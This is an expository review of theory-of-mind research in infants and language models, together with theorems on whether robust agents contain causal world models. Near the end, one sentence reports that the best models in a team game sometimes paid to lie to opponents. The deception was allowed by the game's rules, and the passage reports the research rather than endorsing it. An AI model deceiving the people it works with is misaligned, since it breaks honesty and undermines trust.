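| What stood in the way | Chose the one it had worked less for | Chose the one it had worked harder for |
|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 28.4 | 21.8 |
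| Ramps | 30.9 | 27.1 |
| Trenches | 23.1 | 17.5 |

Learning only that the character went higher for one companion might explain the babies' responses to the barriers, but it does not explain all three experiments, because jumping a wider trench involves no extra height. Liu and colleagues also compared computer models, and only the one with general variables for cost and reward could account for all these results and several older ones.

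The samples were small, and the differences were only a few seconds. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the babies were thinking about how tiring the jump would feel or about the physical work it required. Babies may consider more than physical effort, since *Dangerous Ground* reports that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

### Where Sally thinks the marble is

In the maze experiments, the model assumed that the agent could see everything. The agent's beliefs therefore always matched the facts, and the model could leave them out. When an agent is mistaken, the observer needs separate records of the facts and of the agent's beliefs.

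*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the standard test. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. A child then has to say where Sally will think the marble is. Children usually start giving the right answer, the basket, at about four. Younger children tend to choose the box. Researchers have since given written versions of the test to language models.

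False-belief questions may be hard for reasons unrelated to belief, because a child must understand the words and hold back the true answer. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon therefore tested 15-month-olds without asking a question. The babies saw a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. They looked longer when she reached into the box that now held the toy than when she reached into the one where she had left it. Two years later, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra reported that 25-month-olds look in advance at where a mistaken person will search.

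Many researchers concluded that children understand false beliefs long before they can answer questions about them. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, some think this early understanding is as rich as an adult's.

### Failed replications

The results on looking in advance have not replicated well. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018) failed to find the effect in 48 two- to three-year-olds or in a preregistered study of 78 children aged 25 months. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán and colleagues, 2021) reports a later attempt that used the original films, with help from Southgate and Csibra. Only about half of the 160 toddlers in that study looked at the right place even when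 the task did not involve a false belief. If the films do not lead toddlers to predict what the person will do, the task can't show whether toddlers take beliefs into account.

The ManyBabies consortium, a network of laboratories that repeat infant studies together, designed a new film to avoid this problem. It began with a simpler distinction, between an agent who knows where something is and one who doesn't. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full manuscript.

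In the film, one animal chases another through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In the first four rounds, the chaser sees which box the other animal hides in, enters the tunnel and comes out on that side. In the test, the hiding animal switches boxes. The chaser either watches the switch or is away until it is over, and then enters the tunnel. The researchers measured how the viewers divided their looking between the two exits before the chaser could come out.

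Adults spent about 58% of this time on the exit nearest the hidden animal when the chaser knew where the animal was, and about 38% when the chaser did not. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, spending about 56% when the chaser knew and 66% when it did not. These averages are estimates from the study's statistical model. The toddlers' first looks gave little evidence of a difference between the two conditions.

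Toddlers looked at the correct exit more often than chance in the last practice round, so the film itself was not the problem this time. But their looks became less accurate over the practice rounds, while the adults' became more accurate. The toddlers may have been losing interest, or the longer sequence of events in the test may have confused them. They might also not distinguish knowledge from ignorance in this situation. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) note in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* that testing more babies makes a result more certain but does not show what a look means.

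### What remains of the early-belief claim

The ManyBabies study did not directly test Onishi and Baillargeon's finding, because it involved no false belief and measured predictions instead of surprise. But its result removes much of the support the finding once had from other methods. If toddlers' anticipatory looks don't reliably distinguish a chaser who knows from one who doesn't, those looks are poor evidence that toddlers represent false beliefs.

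Toddlers' preferences between characters also provide some evidence about whether they track what others believe. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022), 15-month-olds watched two characters each open a box for someone who wanted a particular toy. If the two had not seen the toys change places, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the wanted toy used to be. That character had evidently meant to help, but failed. The result is striking, but the three experiments included only 118 toddlers in total, and a much larger ManyBabies study did not confirm the underlying assumption that babies prefer helpful characters.

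*Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months* suggests a different view of how this ability develops. The study measured babies' pupils, which widen when the babies are surprised. It reports that nine-month-olds expected an object to be where another agent wrongly believed it was, while eighteen-month-olds expected it to be where it really was. The younger babies may have replaced their own memory of the object with the agent's view, rather than keeping separate records of the two. The effect in the older babies lasted less than a second and disappeared when the researchers averaged over the whole five-second period, so the finding needs to be replicated.

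Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, propose that children come to understand beliefs in two steps. Babies and toddlers respond in practical ways to a misinformed person they are interacting with, and only at preschool age can children think about the belief itself. This would explain why toddlers might do better when they interact with someone than when they watch a film. Other researchers suggest that babies "register" where someone last encountered an object. That is enough to predict a simple search, but not to work out how a belief combines with the person's other beliefs and wishes.

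### Minds or rules of behaviour?

The main rival explanation is that babies learn regularities in behaviour without representing minds. A baby who has learned that people look for things where they last saw them will expect Onishi and Baillargeon's woman to reach into the first box. The baby needs to remember where she was looking, but not to attribute a belief to her. Some critics go further and suggest that babies respond to accidental features of the displays, such as which movements and colours are new.

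Findings about goals are harder to explain with rules of this kind. A baby who had learned only that the small circle jumps should have found the jump normal after the block disappeared. One could add a rule that things take the shortest available route to where they are going, but that rule already includes a goal. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, separate rules for barriers, ramps and trenches might fit the individual results, but they would not explain why all three kinds of effort led babies to expect the same choice.

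Babies can also combine an agent's preference with a fact they have to infer. In *Infants recruit logic to learn about the social world*, 14-month-olds saw a hand repeatedly choose one toy over another, such as a car over a ball. Screens then hid all but the tops of the toys, and the tops looked the same. When the babies could work out by elimination which toy was still hidden, they used the answer to judge whether a reach for it fitted the earlier choices. A rule linking the hand to a toy's appearance cannot explain this, because the toy's distinctive part was out of sight.

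These results are good evidence that babies represent goals and preferences, but they do not involve false beliefs. In 2011, Senju and colleagues ran one of the most direct tests of the rule about where people search. Some 18-month-olds tried on an opaque blindfold, and others tried on a see-through one that looked the same. They then watched a blindfolded person while a toy changed places. Only the toddlers who had worn the opaque blindfold seemed to expect the person to be mistaken. The person behaved identically for both groups, so a rule about outward behaviour should have led both to the same prediction. But the study measured where the toddlers looked before the person acted, a method that later studies found unreliable.

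## Whether trained networks represent agents

To represent an agent, a network has to distinguish the agent's goals from its movements and the agent's beliefs from the facts. Researchers have tested the first ability mainly in networks shown animations, and the second mainly in language models given stories.

### Babies and networks watch the same films

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapted classic infant experiments into a test for both infants and networks. Its films show simple shapes without faces or limbs moving around a grid, seen from above. Each task has eight films in which a shape behaves consistently, followed by an expected and an unexpected ending.

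Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed these films to 11-month-olds over Zoom and to three small networks. Two of the networks predicted the shape's next movement, and the third predicted the next frame. All three had trained on thousands of simpler films, in which shapes went to objects, preferred one object to another or used a key. Stojnić and colleagues measured a network's surprise by its largest prediction error on any frame.

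One task was a version of Woodward's reaching experiment. A shape repeatedly went to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swapped places. Babies looked longer when the shape went to the other object, in the old place. None of the three networks showed this pattern. One had a larger error when the shape went to its usual object in the new place, so it had learned the shape's usual location rather than its usual object. The other two showed no difference.

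The networks did better with a version of Gergely's jumping circle. After a shape had gone round obstacles to reach an object, their error was larger if it took the same detour with the obstacles gone. But they did not predict that a shape that had earlier taken unnecessary detours would start moving efficiently. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that babies do expect this. The evidence is weak, because the babies' extra looking in that task could easily have been due to chance, and the conclusion relies on finding no clear difference between the two tasks.

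The babies showed no reliable preference in four of the six tasks. Partly for that reason, a hypothetical network that gave every ending the same surprise score would have matched their looking times better than any of the three real networks did.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small and were trained only on the benchmark's training films. Hein and Diepold found in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions* that a video transformer matched the babies more closely, but their analysis of its errors revealed weaknesses not visible in the overall match. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) instead used a Bayesian model with a hand-designed structure. Such a model can show which assumptions about agents are enough for the tasks, but not whether a network would learn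 them.

### Predicting text and modelling its writer

Language models have much richer evidence about agents, because agents wrote their training text. A writer's beliefs and aims shape the words, but critics often argue that a model can't learn about those beliefs and aims because it sees only the words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, replies that a model can infer from a text what sort of agent probably produced it, and use that to predict what comes next.

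Suppose a review of a café comes from either its owner or an unhappy customer. The chance of the next word is then

P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | writer, text) × P(writer | text)

where the sum runs over the possible writers. If the text so far makes the owner 90% likely, and "the soup was" would continue with "delicious" 80% of the time from the owner and 10% from the customer, the chance of "delicious" is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If the text makes the owner only 20% likely, it drops to 0.24. Working out the writer from the words is much like inverse planning, with sentences in place of steps through a maze.

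The formula shows why a model of the writer would help, but it does not show that a network has one, because any perfect predictor would output 0.73 however it computed it. Andreas therefore also surveys experiments in which language models inferred and used information about writers' aims and beliefs, though he acknowledges that the models of 2022 were error-prone.

To continue a story well, a language model has to represent the characters as well as the writer. In the story about Sally, the writer knows that the marble is in the box, but Sally thinks it is in the basket. The model has to predict what Sally will do based on her belief.

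### High scores and transparent bags

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that the best language models passed written false-belief tests about as well as nine-year-olds. Tomer Ullman responded in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023) by making small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so they should expect chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person should expect popcorn, but the model still answered chocolate.

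Such failures may come from a gap in common sense rather than from trouble with beliefs. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps. They found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

High scores are also ambiguous. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that GPT-4 had probably seen published tests during training. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, guarded against this by writing new stories with the same logic. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 with 1,907 people, and all three models scored near the maximum on false-belief stories, both new and old. The GPT models did poorly on alterations like Ullman's.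 But 757 people given the same alterations failed half of them, so failing does not clearly show that a system has no grasp of beliefs.

In tests by Strachan and colleagues, GPT-4 did worse than people on only one kind of test, which involved tactless remarks. In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that it couldn't tell from the story. The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every answer right. LLaMA2 had done better than people on the original question, but possibly only because it tended to answer that characters didn't know, whatever the story.

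Harder tests gave conflicting results. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 matched adults on nested beliefs (what one person thinks another believes about a third) and beat them at six levels of nesting. Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2025), cited in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), used a program to generate stories and search for difficult ones. On those stories, GPT-4o answered 9% of questions correctly and Llama-3.1-70B answered none correctly. Because the search selected stories that exposed the models' weaknesses, these figures exaggerate how often the models would fail on ordinary stories.

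In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend studying language models as researchers study animals, by using a series of different tests to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations.

### Telling a teammate about the ball

Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, devised a game in which a model has to act on beliefs as well as describe them. The model and a teammate, B, play against C and D. The model reads who enters and leaves a room and who moves objects between containers, then learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can tell or ask a player something, with a half-point penalty, or pass without penalty.

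Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and D then swaps the apple for a ball. If B has to name what is in the bag, the model should give up half a point to tell B about the ball. If D puts the apple back before the end, B's belief is true again, so the model should pass instead of telling B anything.

Ackerman tested 28 models released between May 2024 and early 2026. When they had to choose without writing out any reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the newest models matched the ten human players at tracking what others knew. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect.

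Ackerman then ran further checks on models that had at least partly succeeded without reasoning. On rounds that turned on whether B's belief was true or false, these models had chosen correctly only 64.3% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. When asked what a mistaken B thought was in the container, they answered correctly 99.7% of the time. They also chose correctly 97.4% of the time when Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. The models could therefore apply the rules and report B's belief, but they often failed to use that belief when choosing what to do. Their typical mistake was to pay to tell a player something when they should have passed.

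Adding changes in what players knew made the recent models less accurate, while adding irrelevant events had little effect. This suggests that the models were tracking the players' beliefs, and that the drop in accuracy was not just due to longer text.

If a model's own character left the room while others stayed inside, its information might be out of date, so it should ask B. Without reasoning, no model did notably better than chance in these rounds, though people found them no harder than the others. When the models in Ackerman's checks were asked directly whether they knew, they were right only 61.5% of the time. A general rule that players who leave the room miss what happens there should apply to the model's own character as well as B's.

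### Reading beliefs off activations

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang trained linear probes on the attention heads of two small language models. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from one word to another. They trained some probes to predict what a story's main character believed, and others to predict what an all-knowing reader would believe.

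Probes could read the all-knowing reader's view from many attention heads. They could not read the character's view from most heads, but from a few, mainly in the middle layers, they could read both views and whether the two agreed. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes could also read both views from a model that takes video as input.

When Zhu, Zhang and Wang edited the activations, the models' performance on belief questions changed substantially. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that performance also changed on tasks other than the one used to train the probe. The models therefore used the information in those activations, though such edits do not show how the models worked out the belief.

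### Bob, Carla and the lookback

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced that process step by step, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

The model finds the answer with what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It places two copies of the same tag in its activations, one beside information it may need later and one where the question comes up. It then matches the copies to fetch the information. The process runs as follows:

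1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations for "Bob" and "bottle" carry tags that mean "first character" and "first object". "Carla" and "cup" have tags for "second".
2. By layers 33 to 38, copies of Bob's and the bottle's tags sit in the activations for "beer", along with a tag for "first drink". This binds the three words together.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their tags reach the last word of the prompt. The model matches them with the copies at "beer" and brings back the tag "first drink", but not yet the word itself.
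4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses "first drink" to look back a second time, and this time it fetches "beer".

Attention does the matching by comparing the last word with each earlier word, much as slot attention compares slots with regions of a picture. Matching tags give a high score, so most of the weight goes to the right drink.

Prakash and colleagues tested this account by editing the model's activations. They asked about Carla's cup, so the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink. They also ran the model on a story with different drinks and with the characters and containers mentioned in the opposite order, where the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activations at the last word from the tea story into the coffee story.

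When researchers copied activations after layer 56 from the tea story into the coffee story, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word. When they copied activations from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to the coffee story's question and does not appear in the tea story. The account predicts this answer because the copied activations contained only "first drink", and the first drink in the coffee story is beer. Memorising stories or passing the answer along as a word would not explain why the model answered "beer".

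A third lookback handles what characters can see. If Bob can't see Carla, the correct answer to "What does Bob believe is in Carla's cup?" is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer is "coffee". The model makes a tag for the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses it to retrieve information about the person observed. When Prakash and colleagues copied the relevant activations from a story in which one character could see the other, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. They are less sure exactly what this lookback retrieves.

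The stories are a limited test of false belief. Nobody changes a drink after pouring it, so Bob may have no belief about a drink, but he never has a false one. The prompt also included the rule that characters form beliefs only about what they do or can observe. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks in a second set of stories that did include false beliefs, but they could not run all of the experiments on those stories.

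### Whose colour?

When a character is mistaken, the model also has to keep what the character believes separate from what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, using sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that models handle the colour separately from the choice of whose view to report.

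Edits to the part that holds the colour changed answers about reality nearly as much as answers about Anna's belief. A different part, at the question, determined whether the model gave the real colour or the believed one. Steele and colleagues copied this second part from a sentence describing somebody's belief about a different object of a different colour. In every case, the model then switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never gave the other object's colour. The edit therefore made the model answer from a belief without carrying over the content of the belief in the other sentence.

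Removing this part confirmed that models rely on it. When Steele and colleagues removed the directions that select belief in OLMo-2, the model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to zero. When they removed the directions that select reality, its accuracy on questions about reality fell from 100% to 2.2%.

The models also linked belief to sight. In one story, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, a seven-billion-parameter model changed its answer about her belief in 99% of cases. Models of about three billion parameters could not do this reliably. Steele and colleagues used only a few sentence patterns. The models only had to name a property such as a colour or material, so the experiments did not test whether a model can predict what Carol would do.

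### Outdated beliefs, photographs and programs

Sahin and colleagues tested whether models use this mechanism only to represent minds. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and then the owner moves the truck to Juniper Lane. The matching story replaces Alice with a photograph taken before the truck moves. The third version is a short Python program. If list b is a copy of list a, b keeps its old contents when a changes, but if b is another name for a, it changes too. All three tasks require the model to tell whether a record is out of date.

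Sahin and colleagues replaced the output of each attention head, one at a time, with its output on a matching prompt. In Qwen2.5-14B, one group of heads in the middle layers affected whether the model treated a record as outdated, and later heads fetched the answer. The same middle-layer heads tended to matter in all three tasks, which involved beliefs, photographs and code. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with that for photographs and 0.87 with that for code.

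Edits also transferred between tasks. Adding the "outdated" direction from the photograph stories changed answers about Alice slightly more than adding the direction from the belief stories did, and the direction from code had about three-quarters of the effect. Other transfers were weaker, and the belief and photograph directions had less than 40% of the code direction's own effect on the programs.

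In people, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though some researchers question how specific the region is to beliefs. Sahin and colleagues found no such specialisation in the language models, but they do not rule it out. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system that investigates how other models work, reports separate attention heads for world knowledge, personal belief and beliefs attributed to others, and disabling these heads confirmed their roles. The two findings are compatible if the heads for attributed beliefs also respond to what a photograph shows.

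### A model of agents or a set of procedures?

The main evidence for a general model comes from the edits. A lookback works for any names, drinks and containers, and it produced the answer "beer" when the model could not have recalled it from memory. In one model, the part that selects Anna's view also worked when "believes" was replaced with "reckons" or "is convinced". These findings make it very unlikely that the models merely recalled old Sally stories. According to Steele and colleagues, a 2026 study of 41 models with downloadable weights also found that larger models are more sensitive to what a text implies its characters know.

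The case for separate procedures is that the abilities don't always carry over from one task to another. Models could report B's belief without acting on it, and could track what B had missed without recognising what they had missed themselves. In Decrypto, a game in which players give clues that teammates should understand and opponents should not, Sahin and colleagues note that language models did worse than both people and simple programs based on word similarity. The experiments on activations all used short texts and models much weaker than the best of late 2026. None of them showed that the same heads or lookbacks operate in a long conversation or in Ackerman's game.

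There is good evidence that some models represent beliefs separately from facts and use both. But the mechanism looks more like a general way of tracking several versions of the facts than a model of agents, since it treats a person's beliefs much as it treats the contents of a photograph.

Unlike a photograph, an agent such as Alice has goals. None of the edits described here changed a character's goal, so the evidence that language models represent goals comes from behaviour. With reasoning, the best models in Ackerman's game sometimes paid to lie to an opponent who believed the truth and passed when the opponent was already mistaken. Choosing well between these moves requires considering both what the other player believes and that they are an opponent, though Ackerman cannot rule out that the models were imitating deceptions in their training text. Without reasoning, models in the further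 checks often confused teammates with opponents. Even with a list of what everyone knew or believed, they chose correctly only 76.6% of the time when the right move depended on which side the other player was on.

Standard false-belief stories can't test whether a model combines beliefs with goals, because the character nearly always wants to find the object. The model can predict where the character will go just by giving the location the character remembers. A better test would also vary the character's goal. Suppose an edit changes only where Alice thinks a taco truck is, from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The model should then predict that she will drive to Elm Avenue if she wants tacos, but that she will stay away from there if she owes the owner money and wants to avoid him.

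## Whether good generalisation requires a causal model

In the cross-shaped maze, a rat that has learned where the food is can still find it from a new starting point, but a rat that has only learned which way to turn cannot. This suggests that any system able to cope with enough changes must have a model of its surroundings. Several researchers have tried to prove this mathematically, because a proof would apply to people, animals and machines however they learned.

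### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made an influential early attempt in 1970, when they published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

Conant and Ashby's proof establishes less than their paper's title suggests. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), the proof shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its surroundings as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby treated this rule as the model, but the rule may prescribe the same response to every state. If a greenhouse always loses heat at the same rate, a heater that never switches off might regulate it perfectly, and would then count as a model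 of the greenhouse.

Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that such trivial policies can be enough for immediate control but fail when a task requires coordinating several steps. Later theorems avoid the problem by requiring a system to do well at many different tasks, so that no single response works for all of them.

### The premises of the 2024 theorem

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, considered a system that makes a single decision. Its environment is a set of variables joined by a causal graph, which includes every common cause. The system observes some of the variables, decides, and receives a utility, a number that scores how well things turned out. The theorem has four main premises:

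- **Many shifts.** The system must cope with every "local" intervention on the environment, meaning one that changes a variable without taking the others into account. It might fix the variable at one value, add a constant to it, or swap yes for no. The shifts also include random mixtures of these interventions, and they can affect variables that the system never observes.
- **Low regret.** Regret is the utility a system loses compared with the best possible policy. After any shift σ, the system's expected utility must be at least (best possible expected utility after σ) − δ, with the same δ for every shift. A perfect system has δ = 0.
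- **No effect on the environment.** The decision affects the utility, but not the environment variables that also affect the utility. Diagnosing a disease from a scan fits this description, while moving cups around a table does not.
- **Shifts that matter.** Some shifts must change which policy is best. Otherwise the system could follow one policy everywhere without learning anything about the environment, like the heater in the greenhouse.

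The system also knows which shift has occurred, but it can't retrain afterwards. Richens and Everitt compare this to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a particular treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but has to judge the patients' risks without first making random decisions to see what happens.

If a perfect system meets these conditions, an observer who knows the utility function can recover the causal model from the system's decisions alone. The recovered model includes the graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, directly or indirectly. If the system is nearly perfect, the observer recovers an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links. The errors in this model grow in proportion to δ while δ is small.

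The theorem has exceptions only in finely balanced environments. For example, changing X might alter how much Y varies but not its average, while the best decision depends only on the average. A randomly chosen environment has zero probability of being an exception.

Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find a policy with low regret. So for decisions of this kind, a system can handle all the shifts if and only if it has learned the causal model.

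### Finding the flipping point

Decisions alone can reveal probabilities, though this may seem odd. Suppose a system has to guess whether a light, Y, is on, and scores 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. The system knows that the light is on with probability 0.8, so it guesses "on". The observer does not know this probability.

The observer now introduces a shift. With probability q, somebody forces the light off, and otherwise they leave it alone. The system knows q, so for a perfect system the chance that the light is on is 0.8 × (1 − q). The best guess flips from "on" to "off" when this chance falls to a half:

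0.8 × (1 − q) = 0.5, so q = 0.375

The observer tries many values of q and finds that the guess flips at 0.375, so the original probability must be 0.5/(1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If the light were usually off, the observer could use the same method with a shift that sometimes forces it on.

To find out whether another variable, X, affects Y, the observer repeats the procedure with X forced on and then with X forced off:

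| | Guess flips at | Chance that Y is on |
|---|---|---|
| X left alone | q = 0.375 | 0.8 |
| X forced on | q = 0.444 | 0.9 |
| X forced off | q = 0.167 | 0.6 |

Forcing X moves the flipping point, so X affects Y. If X and Y were correlated only because something else controlled both, forcing X would not move the flipping point.

The observer can then work back to earlier causes. Suppose W affects Y only through X, and Y is on with probability 0.9 when X is on and 0.6 when X is off. If the flipping point with W forced on implies a 0.84 chance that Y is on, then X must be on with probability 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains the same idea intuitively. To control an outcome despite disturbances, a system has to know how the outcome's direct causes affect it, then how their own causes affect them, and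 so on back through the graph.

If the system is only nearly perfect, an observer can't locate the flipping point exactly. With δ = 0.1, the system may give either answer when the chance that Y is on lies between 0.45 and 0.55, because the worse guess is then at most 0.1 less likely to be right. The guess could flip anywhere from q = 0.3125 to q = 0.4375, so the observer's estimate of the original 0.8 could be anything from about 0.73 to 0.89. If X raised the chance only from 0.80 to 0.82, the observer might miss its effect.

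The theorem does not show how a system could acquire this knowledge. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observational data almost never settle every question about interventions, so training on such data alone could not guarantee low regret after every shift. Richens and Everitt conclude that learning to handle shifts can involve a hidden causal discovery problem. Solving it requires further assumptions or suitable data from the changed environment.

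### New goals in the same environment

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the system's goal. The environment has a finite number of states, and the system can see the current state and get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either complete a series of repairs or find an engineer. For each goal, the system's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

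The observer again learns probabilities from choices. Suppose a door opens 70% of the times a robot pushes it. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- turn left at the start, then push the closed door ten times and have it open at most k times
- turn right at the start, then push the closed door ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot can't control how often the door opens, so its first turn is in effect a bet on whether the door will open at most k times in ten pushes. When k is 6, the chance of that is 35%, and a perfect robot turns right. When k is 7, the chance is 62%, and it turns left. From the switch at seven, the observer can infer that the door opens about 70% of the time. Using 100 pushes instead of ten would improve the precision of this estimate from about the nearest tenth to about the nearest hundredth.

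For imperfect systems, Richens and colleagues proved that the error in an estimated probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, this limit is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. So a system that meets the bound for very long goals must have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it often fails. It may still know little about rare events. If a door has a one-in-a-thousand chance of jamming, the limit at 101 steps is about 0.005, which is five times that probability.

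The result does not apply to short-sighted systems, which only pursue goals they must achieve with their next action. Such a system needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. For example, it will push a door rather than pull it whether the chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.52 and 0.51. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect system of this kind does not reveal enough through its choices to put useful bounds on any individual probability.

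The model recovered from long goals is a transition model, so it need not show how variables affect each other within a state. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Counterfactuals also can't be recovered, as Nayebi proved for a related set of goals. For example, a transition model might give a cup an even chance of tipping over whether a robot pushes or pulls it. Those probabilities don't determine whether a cup that tipped when pushed would also have tipped if pulled.

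### Actions, hidden states and random choices

The 2024 theorem does not cover most of what robots do, because a robot's actions change its environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended it to decisions that change the environment. Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an example in which a decision affects X, and the observer wants to know whether X affects Y. The observer fixes X at 0, which also cuts off the decision's influence on Y, then finds the flipping point as before, which shows that Y is 0 with probability 0.7. When the observer fixes X at 1, that probability is 0.1, so X affects Y.

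This version requires perfect decisions and an observer who knows in advance which variables the decision directly affects. It does not recover the probabilities of those variables.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem about goals to systems that choose at random. The proof requires δ to be below a half, because a robot that tosses a coin to decide which way to turn always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and nothing about the door can be inferred from its choices. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between one run of successes and one run of failures.

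The theorem still holds when the system cannot see the true state of the environment, and apparently even when it sees nothing at all. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to the true states and have no time limit, so after its first choice a blind robot can achieve them by moving at random, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. It needs the right probabilities only to make that first choice. The theorem might be false if the goals referred to what the robot observes, because the robot might then not need to know about the underlying world. It might also be false if slowness were penalised.

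Nayebi took the other approach and tested systems with bets about future observations. Simple yes-or-no bets show which outcome a system should expect, but they generally do not reveal the exact probabilities. An observer can recover these by having the system choose between the same bet and lotteries with different known chances of winning. The resulting predictions about observations may be compatible with more than one account of the hidden states.

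### A recoverable model and an inner one

These theorems show that a system's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that the system has an inner state that works as a model. In the examples above, the observer, not the system, varies q or k, records the choices and calculates the probabilities. A huge lookup table listing the right choice for every shift or goal would also meet the premises. An observer could extract a causal model from the table, even though the system would choose only by looking up entries.

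One reply is that no real system could learn such a table. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so a system of limited size that handled them all would presumably have to work out its answers from some shared knowledge. This is plausible, but the theorems do not prove it, because their proofs use only a small subset of the goals. Nayebi counts about n × (number of actions) × (number of states)² goals in this subset. With 20 states, five actions and n = 50, that is about 100,000 goals, which would easily fit in a table.

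Nayebi's results on memory give more information about a system's internal states. Suppose that in one case a ball rolls behind a screen and stops there, and in another no ball appears. The scene then looks the same in both cases, but a system betting on whether lifting the screen will reveal a ball should bet differently. If its memory state is the same in both cases, it must bet the same way and will do badly in at least one. A system with low enough regret on such bets must therefore have different memory states for the two cases. These states carry information about the hidden ball and affect what the system does, so they nearly meet the earlier definition of a representation, but the result does not require the system to reuse them for other tasks.

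Researchers can also look inside a network, as they did with Othello-GPT. Richens and colleagues object that using activation edits to show that a system has a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting sensible behaviour after an edit assumes that the system already has a causal model. This objection seems too strong. The edits to Othello-GPT could have led it to predict illegal moves, so the experiment tested that assumption.

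### Working out what has changed

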